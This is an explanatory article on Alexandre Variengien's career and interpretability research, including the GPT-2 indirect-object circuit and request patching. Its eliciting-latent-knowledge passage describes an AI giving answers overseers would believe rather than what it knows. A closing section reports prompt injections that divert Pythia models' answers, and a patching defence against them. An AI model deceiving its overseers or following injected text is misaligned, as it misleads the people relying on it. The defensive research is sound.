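# Alexandre Variengien: research, career and views on AI

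## Who is Alexandre Variengien, and what did he work on before AI safety?

Alexandre Variengien is a French computer scientist. AI safety researchers know him mainly for a joint 2022 study of how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes a sentence. The OECD describes him as a co-founder of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French non-profit that promotes research and discussion on AI safety. Earlier, as a student, he did two internships on much smaller neural networks, which are programs made of simple units joined by numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the desired ones. In each internship, he and his co-authors also built a tool for looking inside the network they had trained. He later pursued the same interest with language models.

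Variengien gives the following dates on his homepage.

| Dates | Place | Study or post |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | Lycée Champollion, Grenoble | Preparatory classes in mathematics, physics and computer science |
| 2019–2020 | ENS de Lyon | Bachelor's degree in computer science |
| May–July 2020 | Mnemosyne team, Bordeaux | Internship on recurrent neural networks |
| 2020–2021 | ENS de Lyon | First year of master's degree |
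| April–July 2021 | Oslo Metropolitan University | Internship on self-organizing systems |
| 2021–2022 | EPFL, Lausanne | Second year of master's degree, in a double-degree program with ENS de Lyon |
| August 2022 – February 2023 | Redwood Research, Berkeley | Internship on the inner workings of language models |
| February–August 2023 | Conjecture, London | Master's thesis |
| December 2023 – July 2024 | CeSIA, Paris | Co-founder and researcher |
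| October 2024 – May 2025 | EU AI Office, Brussels | Technology specialist |
| June–October 2025 | PIBBSS, San Francisco | Research fellow |
| Since November 2025 | Tallinn | Researcher on AI tools for online communities |

At Lyon he took optional courses in neurology, evolution and dynamical systems, and the biology shows in both of his student projects.

### Bordeaux, 2020: two networks learn the same small language

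In Bordeaux, Variengien worked with Xavier Hinaut, who models how children and brains acquire language. In *A Journey in ESN and LSTM Visualisations on a Language Task*, Variengien and Hinaut (2020) compared two kinds of recurrent network. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries an internal state forward, so its state after the last word of a sentence depends on the whole sentence.

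A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, has memory cells with gates, which are learned functions with values between 0 and 1. The gates set how much of the old memory to keep, how much new material to write and how much to pass on. The memory update is c(t) = f · c(t−1) + i · c̃(t), where f is the forget gate, i is the input gate and c̃(t) is the new candidate content. Training is slow because adjusting every weight requires tracing the error back through every word of the sentence.

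An echo state network, or ESN, avoids most of that work. Its designer connects a large pool of units, the reservoir, at random and never changes the connections. The state r follows the rule r(t) = (1 − α) · r(t−1) + α · tanh(W · r(t−1) + V · x(t)), where x is the incoming word, W and V are the fixed random weights, and the leak rate α sets how quickly new input displaces old. Training changes only the final layer, which learns to compute the answer from the reservoir's state.

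The task imitated an infant who hears a sentence while looking at a scene. A small grammar produced sentences about one or two objects (a cup, a bowl, a glass or an orange), sometimes with a colour and a position. The network received the words in order and had to output a description of the scene. The training target always described the objects in full, even when the sentence left out the colour, so the network had to learn from many examples which word went with which feature. Variengien and Hinaut counted an output as valid if it contained everything the sentence stated, and as exact if it also contained nothing else.

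Each network trained on 1,000 sentences, and the results are averages over 30 runs. The LSTM failed to give a valid output for 0.037% of test sentences and the ESN for 0.21%. They failed to give the exact output for 1.5% and 5.7%, respectively. But the LSTM took 410 seconds to train on a laptop, compared with 47 for the ESN. The ESN overtook the original 20-unit LSTM as the vocabulary grew, even with the settings chosen for four objects, because the LSTM's error rose steeply as soon as objects were added. A 40-unit LSTM had a lower exact error than the ESN up to 15 objects and a higher one beyond that, while an 80-unit LSTM did worse than the ESN at every vocabulary size.

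Variengien and Hinaut acknowledge in the paper that the comparison was uneven in one respect. The ESN's settings came from an extensive random search in an earlier study, while they did almost no such search for the LSTM. The ninefold difference in training time doesn't include the time spent on that search, and the LSTM's trouble with larger vocabularies may be partly due to weaker tuning. Their 2020 conference poster, *Recurrent Neural Networks Models for Developmental Language Acquisition*, has the subtitle "Reservoirs Outperform LSTMs", which is true only for the larger vocabularies. The result held up in a wider test. Hinaut, Oota and colleagues, including Variengien, used three datasets, including complex commands to robots, and found that reservoirs did better in most experiments (*Modelling Cross-Situational Learning on Full Sentences in Few Shots with Simple RNNs*, 2024).

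The part of the study closest to his later work examined what the networks' units responded to. One LSTM cell reacted far more to "and", which separates the two objects, than to any other word. This is unsurprising because training shapes every cell in an LSTM. The ESN's reservoir has random, frozen connections, but it also contained a unit that reacted mostly to "and", and the trained output layer had given that unit heavy weight. Variengien and Hinaut concluded that the LSTM creates useful features, while the ESN selects them from a random set.

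Single units gave only a partial picture, so the pair also built a visualisation method called Recurrent States Space Visualisations (RSSviz). It collects the network's internal states over many sentences and uses a standard algorithm, UMAP, to place similar states close together on a flat map. Each sentence then becomes a path across the map. The ESN's map had two "continents", one for each object, with the word "and" along the border. The LSTM's map had scattered islands in a nested order, with a region for each description of the first object and smaller regions inside it for the second. Two sentences that described the same first object in different words arrived at the same spot at the word "and", so by then the LSTM had kept the content of the description but not its wording.

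A patch of mixed colours on the ESN's map also led the pair to a group of sentences in which "middle" appeared close to "and". In these sentences, the ESN had assigned the middle position to both objects. They were cautious about how widely the method applies, since they had tried it on two architectures and a single artificial task.

### Oslo, 2021: a grid of cells balances a pole

The following spring Variengien moved to neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by the same small neural network, with each cell seeing only its neighbours. Other researchers had trained such grids to grow shapes and repair them after damage, much as living tissue does. In *Towards Self-organized Control*, Variengien, Pontes-Filho and colleagues (2021) investigated whether a grid could also control another system. Stefano Nichele and Sidney Pontes-Filho discussed the initial idea. Variengien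 ran the experiments and drafted the paper, supervised by Nichele, Pontes-Filho and Tom Glover.

They chose the cart-pole task, a standard toy problem. A pole is hinged to a cart, and a controller must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. The controller receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The run ends when the pole falls or the cart hits a wall.

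The grid measured 32 by 32 cells, and each cell held six numbers, called channels. One carried information, two marked whether the cell was an input or an output, and three had no preset role. Eight input cells sat in a ring, two for each measurement, so that each measurement would still be available if one of its cells was lost. Two output cells sat near the centre, one for each push. The shared update rule had 1,854 adjustable parameters. Each cell had an even chance of updating at every step, so the rule could not depend on all the cells updating together.

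To choose each push, the team wrote the current measurements into the input cells, let the grid run for 50 to 60 updates, and took the push whose output cell had the higher value. They then wrote the next measurements into the same grid without resetting it.

The team used deep Q-learning for training, in which a network learns to estimate Q, the total future reward that each action will bring. Later rewards count for less, here by a factor of 0.95 per step. The reward was 1 with the cart at the centre of the track, shrank to 0 towards the edges, and was −100 for a failure. For each stored step, the target was the reward received plus 0.95 times the highest Q estimated for the next state. After a failure there was no next state, so the target was the reward alone. Training reduced the squared difference between the target and the value in the output cell. The team also overwrote circular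 patches of half the stored grids with random numbers and added noise to the updates, to encourage the rule to recover from disruption.

When the team trained the grid directly to balance the pole, it got stuck producing constant outputs whatever the inputs. The team attributed this to the error signal used to correct the rule, which fades as it passes back through the many applications of that rule between an input cell and an output cell. They therefore started with an easier task, training both output cells to show the average of the inputs. This forced the rule to carry information across the grid and keep the cells stable. They then trained the grid to balance the pole.

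After that, the grid went from random numbers to a fixed pattern within about 50 updates. The pattern held while small areas around the input cells fluctuated with the cart's motion. Separately trained grids settled into quite different patterns. The scores below are the mean and standard deviation of the number of steps before failure, over 100 runs of one trained model.

| | No damage | Damage just after new inputs | Damage at any time |
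|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 13,273 ± 11,905 | 2,598 ± 2,241 | 392 ± 283 |
| With noise | 1,296 ± 899 | 740 ± 473 | 346 ± 214 |

In the best case, the spread is nearly as large as the mean, so many runs must have ended far earlier than 13,273 steps. The two damage tests also differ in frequency as well as timing. Damage just after new inputs came once every two input updates on average, while damage at any time came once every four. The grid did much worse in the second test despite half as much damage, because damage could now occur shortly before the readout. It had learned to recover in training, where it always had at least 50 updates to do so.

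The team also removed input cells, which never happened in training. With noise and damage on, deleting one of the two pole-angle cells cut the mean score to 54, while deleting the other left it at 925, so the duplicate cells were poor substitutes for each other. Without noise or damage, the grid lasted 3,927 steps on average with both cart-position cells gone. Variengien and colleagues took this as evidence that cart position mattered little, though the score was less than a third of that with all the inputs.

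They drew influence maps to see where information travelled. They multiplied one input by a random number between −1 and 1, let the grid run, and measured how far each cell ended up from its value in an unperturbed run. They repeated this for every input cell, averaging over 50 sets of measurements with four grids each. In one model the influence stayed local and drifted to the right, and the inputs whose loss did the least harm were on the right-hand side. The team guessed that the rule amounted to passing information rightwards. In another model the cells varied so much without any perturbation that the map was hard to read. The team warned against reading much into these maps.

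Variengien and colleagues presented the controller as a proof of concept. They acknowledged that the grid learned less efficiently than ordinary methods, that they had not optimized the training, and that the finished system could not adapt to a new environment. They also put an interactive version online, where readers can click to damage the grid and watch it regrow.

A few researchers built on the idea. *A Unified Substrate for Body-Brain Co-evolution* (2022) took its control phase from the cart-pole study and used a single neural CA for both a robot's body and its controller, a combination the Oslo team had suggested. Guichard tried to fix the unstable training in a 2024 master's thesis at Delft, *Critically Pre-Trained Neural Cellular Automata as Robot Controllers*. New forms of pre-training helped considerably on the cart-pole, but Q-learning failed outright on the harder task of landing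 a simulated spacecraft.

### The turn to AI safety

Variengien's first dated step into AI safety was in May 2022, during his year at EPFL, when he won a prize in a contest run by the student group EA UC Berkeley. The contest was for "distillations", shorter and clearer explanations of difficult research, and his was on "eliciting latent knowledge", a problem that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, introduced in a 2021 report. An AI system may have information that its human overseers lack. If they train it by rewarding answers that look right to them, it may learn to give the answers they would believe, even when its own information indicates otherwise. The aim is to find a training method that gets the system to report the information it has. In August 2022, Variengien joined Redwood Research and began to study the internal workings of language models.

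A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, called a token, from the text before it. GPT-2 and most later language models are transformers, networks built in layers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in the text, and every layer adds to the numbers in each list. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and other components then process each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to compute a probability for every possible next token. The model learns the rules for all this during training, rather than having them written by a person, and stores them in its weights, which look like nothing but numbers to a human reader. Mechanistic interpretability is the research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by what its internal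 parts compute. Researchers in the field often look for a circuit, a subset of the components that together carry out one behaviour. In activation patching, one of their main tests, they run the model on two different texts, replace an internal value from one run with the value from the other, and check whether the prediction changes. The Oslo influence maps relied on a simpler version of this method, which disturbed the input instead of swapping an internal value.

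## What did his work at Redwood Research show about GPT-2?

Variengien's main work as an intern at Redwood was *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022), a paper he wrote with Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy, Buck Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt. It explained how GPT-2 small continues a certain kind of unfinished sentence. The main example was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause, so the team called the task indirect object identification, or IOI. They knew of no larger attempt to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output.

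GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 117 million parameters, was already tiny by 2022 standards, but it handles this task well. The team scored it by logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

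### One sentence through the circuit

The team proposed that the model in effect finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. The proposed circuit uses 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, which are arranged in 12 layers of 12, and groups those 26 into seven classes. Each head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position so far. It attends most to the positions whose keys fit the query, and copies information, called the value, from them.

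In the example, the computation starts at the second "John". Three duplicate token heads attend from there to the first "John" and record its position. Four induction heads get the same information indirectly. Two previous token heads have already copied information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went", and the induction heads retrieve it from there at the second "John".

The remaining heads act at the last word, "to". Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John", pick up the signal that the name is a repeat, and add it to the queries of the name mover heads. This steers the three name movers away from both occurrences of "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name mover heads lower the score of whatever name they attend to. The team guessed that these heads keep the model from being too confident, since training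 penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The last class, eight backup name mover heads, normally copies little but takes over if someone removes the name movers.

### Working backwards from the answer

Ordinary activation patching couldn't have separated these roles. Replacing an early head's output also changes every later head that reads it, so the effect on the prediction combines the head's direct influence with its influence through other heads. The team developed path patching, which changes only what one head sends to one chosen receiver. For each sentence, they made a second version with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice and there was no right answer. Then they did the following for each head.

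1. They ran the model on both sentences and stored the output of every head.
2. They ran the original sentence again with the chosen head's output taken from the partner and all other heads held fixed, and recorded what the receiver would have got.
3. They ran the original once more, gave the receiver that recorded input, and let the rest of the model run normally.
4. They measured the change in logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

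The team first looked for heads that directly affected the final output and found that only a few in the last layers mattered much. Patching three of them cut the logit difference sharply, and patching two others raised it. The team then simulated each of the three heads attending fully to a name and checked whether that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most. This happened over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head, so the team called the three heads "name movers". Next, the team looked for heads that affected the output through the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads. Repeating the procedure on the S-inhibition heads' values led to the duplicate token and induction heads, and from there to the previous token heads.

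Activation patching still helped show what the S-inhibition heads pass on. The team replaced the heads' output with output from altered sentences and found two signals, one for the position of the repeated name and one for the name itself. Let P be 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. Let T be 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it is for an unrelated name, and −1 if it is for the other name. The logit difference was roughly 2.31 · P + 0.99 · T, with an average error of 7% of the normal value, so the position signal counts for more than twice as much as the name signal. With both signals reversed, the model preferred "John" nearly as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

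The team discovered the backup heads unexpectedly when it knocked out all three name movers at once to check that it had missed nothing. To knock out a head, the team replaced its output with its average over the three-name sentences, which keeps constant information such as the grammar and removes what varies. An earlier version of the work averaged over normal IOI sentences, where some name always occurs twice. Those averages still contained the information that a name was repeated, so knocking out the duplicate token heads seemed to do very little.

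Removing the name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. The team classed the eight strongest of these as backups, using a cut-off they called arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers. The team suspected that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test this.

### Three tests, and a stricter one

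The team set three criteria for a good circuit. F is the average logit difference, M is the whole model, and C is the circuit, meaning the model with every attention head outside the circuit knocked out.

Faithfulness measures how close F(C) is to F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance. This result relied partly on the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately and which the team left in place. Knocking out every MLP after the first layer left the model unable to do the task, and the paper doesn't explain what these MLPs contribute.

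The completeness test checks whether the circuit leaves out a second mechanism that does the same job. If the circuit contains everything relevant, removing any set of its heads K from both the circuit and the model should affect them equally, so the gap |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should always be small. With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, too many to check. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. But a greedy search, which added heads one by one to widen the gap, found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference. The circuit therefore failed this version of the test, and the team couldn't interpret the sets, which mixed heads from several classes.

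The minimality test checks whether every head is needed. A head passes if removing it makes a real difference after some set of other heads has been removed. All 26 heads passed, though the threshold was low. The weakest contributed about 1% of the original logit difference.

The 87% looks less impressive because a smaller circuit in the same paper came closer to the full model. The team built this naive circuit from 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads and with fewer heads from some other classes. Its gap to the full model was only 0.1, smaller than the 26-head circuit's. The larger circuit did better only in the completeness test with random sets and whole classes, and both did badly under the greedy search. Faithfulness alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a circuit is the right one.

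Wang and colleagues also predicted from the circuit that repeating "Mary" would cause errors if the model relies on detecting repeated names. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of "John" instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%. The team acknowledged that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

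They thought the most interesting discoveries were general ones: heads that communicate by pointing to a location instead of copying its content, heads that compensate for lost ones, and heads that work against the right answer. They could not say why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or exactly how the model encodes the position signal. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, published the paper in 2023 after its program chairs asked for a more critical discussion of limitations and fewer overstated claims. The earlier workshop abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28 heads instead of 26 and describes the task as requiring "logical reasoning", a phrase missing from the later abstract.

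Variengien later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter test that Redwood had developed. The researcher specifies which paths through the network matter, and the method feeds all the other paths with values from different inputs. If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before. Variengien used sentences with the same template and random names as the different inputs. When he let the circuit's paths pass through MLPs, the logit difference was 1.85, about 50% of the original. When he allowed only direct connections between the circuit's heads, it fell to 0.83, or 22%. Both results varied widely across sentences, with standard deviations larger than the averages.

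He concluded that the explanation was worse than he had thought from the faithfulness score, but not bad enough to cast strong doubt on the paper's claims. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many other paths also matter and nobody can describe them concisely. Part of the drop comes from the method itself, which uses values from particular sentences, and these disrupt the model more than averages do. The method also restricts individual paths, while the faithfulness test restricts only heads.

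### REMIX and the greater-than study

Causal scrubbing was also meant to be the working method of REMIX (the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment), a residency in Berkeley in the winter of 2022–23 planned for 30 to 50 people. Redwood modelled the projects on its earlier investigations, including the IOI study. Variengien worked there as a research manager and led a team of ten residents.

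*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) was a second well-known study of GPT-2 small. The researchers gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which any two digits above 32 would sensibly complete. Michael Hanna and Ollie Liu did the first experiments, Hanna did the final ones and drafted the paper, and Variengien supervised the experiments and the writing.

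The model does this well, giving valid years an average of 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones. To find the circuit, the trio used path patching with partner sentences whose start year ended in 01. This makes a component that normally favours years above 32 favour years above 01, so the model gives more wrong answers.

This circuit relies mainly on MLPs, unlike the one for IOI. Seven attention heads in the middle and later layers attend to the "32" and carry it to the end of the sentence. The last four MLPs then make the comparison in steps. The first mainly feeds the other three, the next two raise the scores of all the later years, and the last raises the scores of roughly the 50 years after the start date, which seems to cap the length of the war. No single unit inside an MLP can do the comparison, but in the one MLP that the trio examined closely, the ten most important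 units added together roughly reproduced it.

The score was 72.7% when only the circuit received the real sentences and the rest of the model received the 01 sentences. Hanna and colleagues put this at 89.5% of the original performance. When the inputs were swapped, the score fell to −36.6%, so the model needs the circuit.

They then asked whether GPT-2 had learned something general about numbers. The same circuit handled prices and other events with a start and an end, but it was also active where it shouldn't have been. Given an event that "ended" in 1732 and "started" in 17-something, the model still predicted a later year, though the start had to come earlier. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", where YY stands for two digits, it wrongly repeated YY. The model's internal representations of numbers lay in order along a curve, which seemed a plausible basis for the comparison, but removing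 that structure barely changed the results. The trio placed the ability somewhere between memorization and real arithmetic.

### How the IOI circuit has held up

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether the IOI heads do anything beyond IOI. They first reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 medium, a larger model, then studied a task that looks different, in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them. About 78% of the most important heads were the same in both tasks. GPT-2 medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, partly because its inhibition heads were active but not aimed at the wrong answers. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to act as they do in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This is the best evidence that the Redwood team had found reusable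 parts rather than a quirk of one sentence type. Variengien went on to look for structure shared across models at Conjecture.

The three-step rule has held up less well than the heads. It doesn't determine an answer when both names occur twice, yet GPT-2 small usually gets such sentences right. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) compared the average logit differences of the whole model and the circuit alone on sentences that repeat "Mary".

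| Sentence | Whole model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original form | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit outperformed the model it was supposed to explain, which is a warning sign. Nainani and colleagues traced the cause to the test's knockouts, which close every path into the duplicate token heads except the one from the second "John". The circuit therefore doesn't detect that "Mary" is also repeated, so it always suppresses "John" and gets the right answer. When the team searched from scratch for circuits for the new sentences, they found the same 26 heads with 10 or 20 extra connections. These circuits recovered about 77% of the model's performance. The original list of heads still applied, but the rule is too simple to explain what the heads do together.

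GPT-2 small also fails on some sentences, which the averages in the original paper don't show. For the post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, the blogger ronakrm ran the model on all nine million sentences that fit one of the paper's two name orders. It gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one in 1.35% of them, and the errors clustered. When Lisa was the subject and Katie the indirect object, the average difference between the two logits was close to zero. GPT-2 medium and large failed on less than 0.1% of the sentences, with no obvious pattern.

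The circuit rarely reproduces such errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared it with GPT-2 small sentence by sentence. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong, and gave the correct name on the rest. Circuits found by automated methods also missed most of the errors. Restoring heads at 63 additional places raised the share of reproduced errors from 14% to 75% on new sentences, with almost no loss elsewhere. The original circuit therefore explains GPT-2 small's successes much better than its failures, which matters if interpretability is meant to catch failures. Zhang and colleagues also found that the circuit's faithfulness fell from 96% to 64% when they used values from particular sentences instead of averages, which is roughly what one would expect from Variengien's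 own check.

GPT-2 small may not have a single IOI circuit. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced the circuit separately for each sentence. The traces fell into distinct groups depending on which name came first, and the heads received different signals in each group. Variengien had suspected something similar when he saw how much his scrubbing results varied, though he thought the names were responsible. The task doesn't require such a complex circuit. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a model with one layer and two heads on a symbolic version with six names, and it made no mistakes. GPT-2 has to predict all kinds of text with the same heads, which may be why its solution is so much more complex.

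Researchers still use the study, mainly to test new methods, because they can compare their results with a circuit that others have mapped head by head. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) made IOI one of four tasks in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, and ran it on models up to Llama-3.1 8B, about 70 times the size of GPT-2 small. They also split faithfulness into two measures, because researchers had been using the word both for how well a circuit performs and for how closely it matches the model. *IBCircuit* (2026) tests its method on both IOI and greater-than, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, checks six methods against the original classes of heads.

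That popularity makes the circuit a less reliable test when the method under test is itself a language model, because an AI agent that appears to rediscover the circuit may only have memorized it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit, down to the numbers of individual heads, though it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

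## What did he find at Conjecture, and how did he judge strategies for AI safety?

In February 2023, Variengien moved to Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, to write his master's thesis. The IOI study had explained one behaviour of one small model, head by head. He now wanted to know whether language models have "organs", large parts that do the same job in many models. If they do, researchers might be able to check or correct a model without understanding all its components. He explained this aim in a December 2023 post, *A Universal Emergent Decomposition of Retrieval Tasks in Language Models*, and noted that the project was independent of Conjecture's main research agenda.

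### Input swap graphs

His first tool at Conjecture still examined one component at a time. In the IOI study, the team had to guess what a head was passing on before designing altered sentences to test the guess. In *Input Swap Graphs* (May 2023), Variengien proposed a method that doesn't require this guess.

The method uses about a hundred sentences and one component of the model. For every pair of sentences, the researcher runs the model on one, feeds the other to the component, and measures how much the model's predictions change. In the resulting graph, each sentence is a point, and strong links join sentences that can replace each other with little effect. The researcher then looks for what the sentences in each cluster share, because the component probably encodes that feature.

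Variengien tried this on the IOI circuit, where he already knew most of the answers. For one of the name mover heads, the clusters matched the name of the indirect object. For an S-inhibition head, they matched the order of the two names, and each cluster contained looser groups based on the subject's name. This fits the original study, which found a strong position signal and a weaker name signal. He also made a new finding in another model with the same architecture as GPT-2 small, where the clusters for one head matched the gender of the subject. He then found a similar head among the backup name movers in GPT-2 small itself. Gender isn't obviously useful for the task, and he didn't know how the model used it.

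The graphs can mislead because two sentences may be interchangeable by coincidence. Variengien gave the example of a program that adds two numbers and reports only whether the sum is odd or even. Sums of 4 and 6 would be in the same cluster, even though the program stored different values.

He also compared GPT-2 small with three larger models, of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The overall pattern of roles looked surprisingly similar, but in the two biggest models many components matched none of the eight features he had listed. He then tried to change the models' answers by feeding different sentences to the heads that seemed to copy names. Even when he altered more than 10% of the heads, he couldn't make the large models favour the new name as strongly as they had favoured the old one. The evidence from heads was suggestive of a resemblance between the models, but he got a much clearer result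 when he studied whole layers.

### Moving a question from one prompt to another

That result is the core of the thesis. Variengien had the idea, ran the experiments and wrote the first draft of the paper, while Eric Winsor gave regular feedback and helped run the largest models. They released it in December 2023 and revised it for ICLR 2025. *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2025) studies retrieval tasks, in which a model has to find a piece of information in the text it has just read. Each task consists of a context, such as a short story, and a request, such as a question about it.

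Suppose one prompt has a story about Alice in London and asks for the city, so the right answer is "London". Another has a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character, so the right answer is "Bob". The experiment is a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on the Alice prompt and save the list of numbers at the last position after a chosen layer.
2. Run the model on the Bob prompt, and at the same layer replace the list at the last position with the saved one.
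3. Let the remaining layers finish, and read off the answer.

The answer depends on the layer. The table uses this example to illustrate the pattern that the pair found in Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

| Layer of the swap | Patched model's answer | What the saved list brings with it |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 13 | Bob | Nothing that affects the answer |
| Layers 15–16 | Paris | The question, but not yet its answer |
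| After layer 27 | London | The finished answer |

"Paris" is surprising because it isn't the right answer to either prompt. It answers the Alice prompt's question using the Bob prompt's story. If R₁ is the request from the Alice prompt and C₂ the context from the Bob prompt, the model has computed R₁(C₂). The swap changes only the last position, so the later layers still have access to the story about Bob, but not the one about Alice. They use the request for a city to retrieve "Paris" from Bob's story. If the saved list had already contained the answer, the model would have output "London".

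Variengien and Winsor call this request patching. When they patched at the best layer, Pythia-2.8b gave the combined answer as accurately as it normally answers questions. Patching also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the list seems to represent the question's meaning rather than the prompt's layout.

The experiment doesn't show where the model interprets the question. In Pythia-2.8b the success rate jumped from zero to its maximum between layers 14 and 15, but interpreting the question probably takes several layers. The pair suspected that the model does much of this earlier in the text, at the words of the question, and then copies the result to the last position. In the post they describe the layer as an interface between understanding the request and retrieving the answer.

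Hendel, Geva and Globerson had independently done a similar experiment with prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Banana →". When they copied the internal values at the last arrow into a prompt without examples, the model often performed the same task. The post describes a case in which the two ideas lead to different predictions. One prompt ended in "B:", and the model had to repeat whatever had come after B earlier. Variengien and Winsor copied its list of internal values into a prompt that ended in "C:", where 3 had come after B and E after C. A general instruction to repeat whatever had come after the prompt's last letter would have produced E. The model answered 3, so the list must have carried the more specific request to find what came after B.

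### How general is the split?

To test many tasks in the same way, the pair built ORION, a collection of 15 datasets in six domains: question answering, translation, factual recall, variable binding, type hints in computer code, and induction (continuing a pattern from earlier in the text). They labelled each context with a small table and each request with a database query, such as SELECT Name FROM Context WHERE Role=City. Within a dataset, every request had to have an answer in every context, so they could pair any two prompts and know in advance what a patched model should output.

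They ran 18 open models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2 families, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. For each task, they averaged the results of 100 swaps at every layer. They kept the 106 combinations of model and task in which the model was right more than 70% of the time. In 98 of these, the patched model gave the combined answer at least 70% of the probability the model normally gave a right answer. In 56, the figure was above 90%.

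The effect failed most clearly on the abstract version of the induction task, where it seemed to be absent in large models. Variengien and Winsor guessed that the task is so simple, and large models so wide, that the models don't need to separate the two steps. In most models, the best layer for induction also came earlier than for the other tasks. Llama 2 70b, the largest model, was an exception, with its best layer between 39 and 43 for every task. They couldn't tell whether size or architecture was the reason.

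The word "universal" in the paper's title is therefore a little strong. Every request asked for a single attribute, and the 70% cut-off removed the tasks that a model did poorly on. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and only two had been trained to follow instructions. A reader of the post asked about stories with several characters and questions such as where Alice comes from. Variengien guessed that the result would carry over, perhaps with more steps, but he hadn't tested it.

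Asked whether he had also looked at the saved lists themselves, he said he hadn't, but suggested mapping them with UMAP, the algorithm behind his visualisations in Bordeaux. He expected the lists to form one cluster in the early layers, then one for each request, then one for each answer. He had preferred to intervene in the model because the numbers alone don't show which differences affect its computation.

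### The split disappears up close

The pair also examined individual heads and MLPs in Pythia-2.8b on the question-answering task. No fixed set of components retrieved the answer. Some heads, for example, helped retrieve the city when it had a particular name, such as Cusco, but contributed little otherwise. The layers divided the work the same way across prompts, but the components involved changed with superficial details. Franco and colleagues later found a similar dependence on the prompt in the IOI circuit.

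To check whether the swap made the model answer in an artificial way, they also wrote ordinary prompts containing the second story and the first question. The late components behaved similarly in both cases, with a relative difference of less than 12%. This supports the claim that the patched model was using its normal method of retrieval, although the pair described the case study as preliminary.

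Later evidence on retrieval is mixed. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters extract facts from companies' annual reports. They removed the attention heads that mattered most for one task and measured the effect on seven others. Within each model the damage spread widely, so the tasks rely on some of the same heads, but the same comparison across models gave inconsistent results. Shared organs may therefore exist only at the coarse scale that Variengien chose, though Anand and colleagues did not test request patching.

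### A defence against prompt injection

Variengien and Winsor also tried to apply the result to prompt injections, in which text inside the material a model is reading diverts it from the user's request. They added such text to the stories and asked for the city each time. A claim that the next story was set in another city worked on Pythia-410m, and a false location repeated seven times in Russian worked on the larger Pythia-12b. A direct command to give a certain answer to every question worked on neither model and served as a control.

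For the defence, a person checks one clean prompt, and the researcher uses request patching to copy its request into all the untrusted prompts. Nobody needs to know the right answers to the untrusted prompts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | No injection | "Next story" text | Russian text | Blunt command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 97 | 0 | 84 | 100 |
| Pythia-410m, patched | 100 | 70.5 | 100 | 100 |
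| Pythia-12b | 100 | 90.5 | 15.5 | 100 |
| Pythia-12b, patched | 98 | 89.5 | 97.5 | 98.5 |

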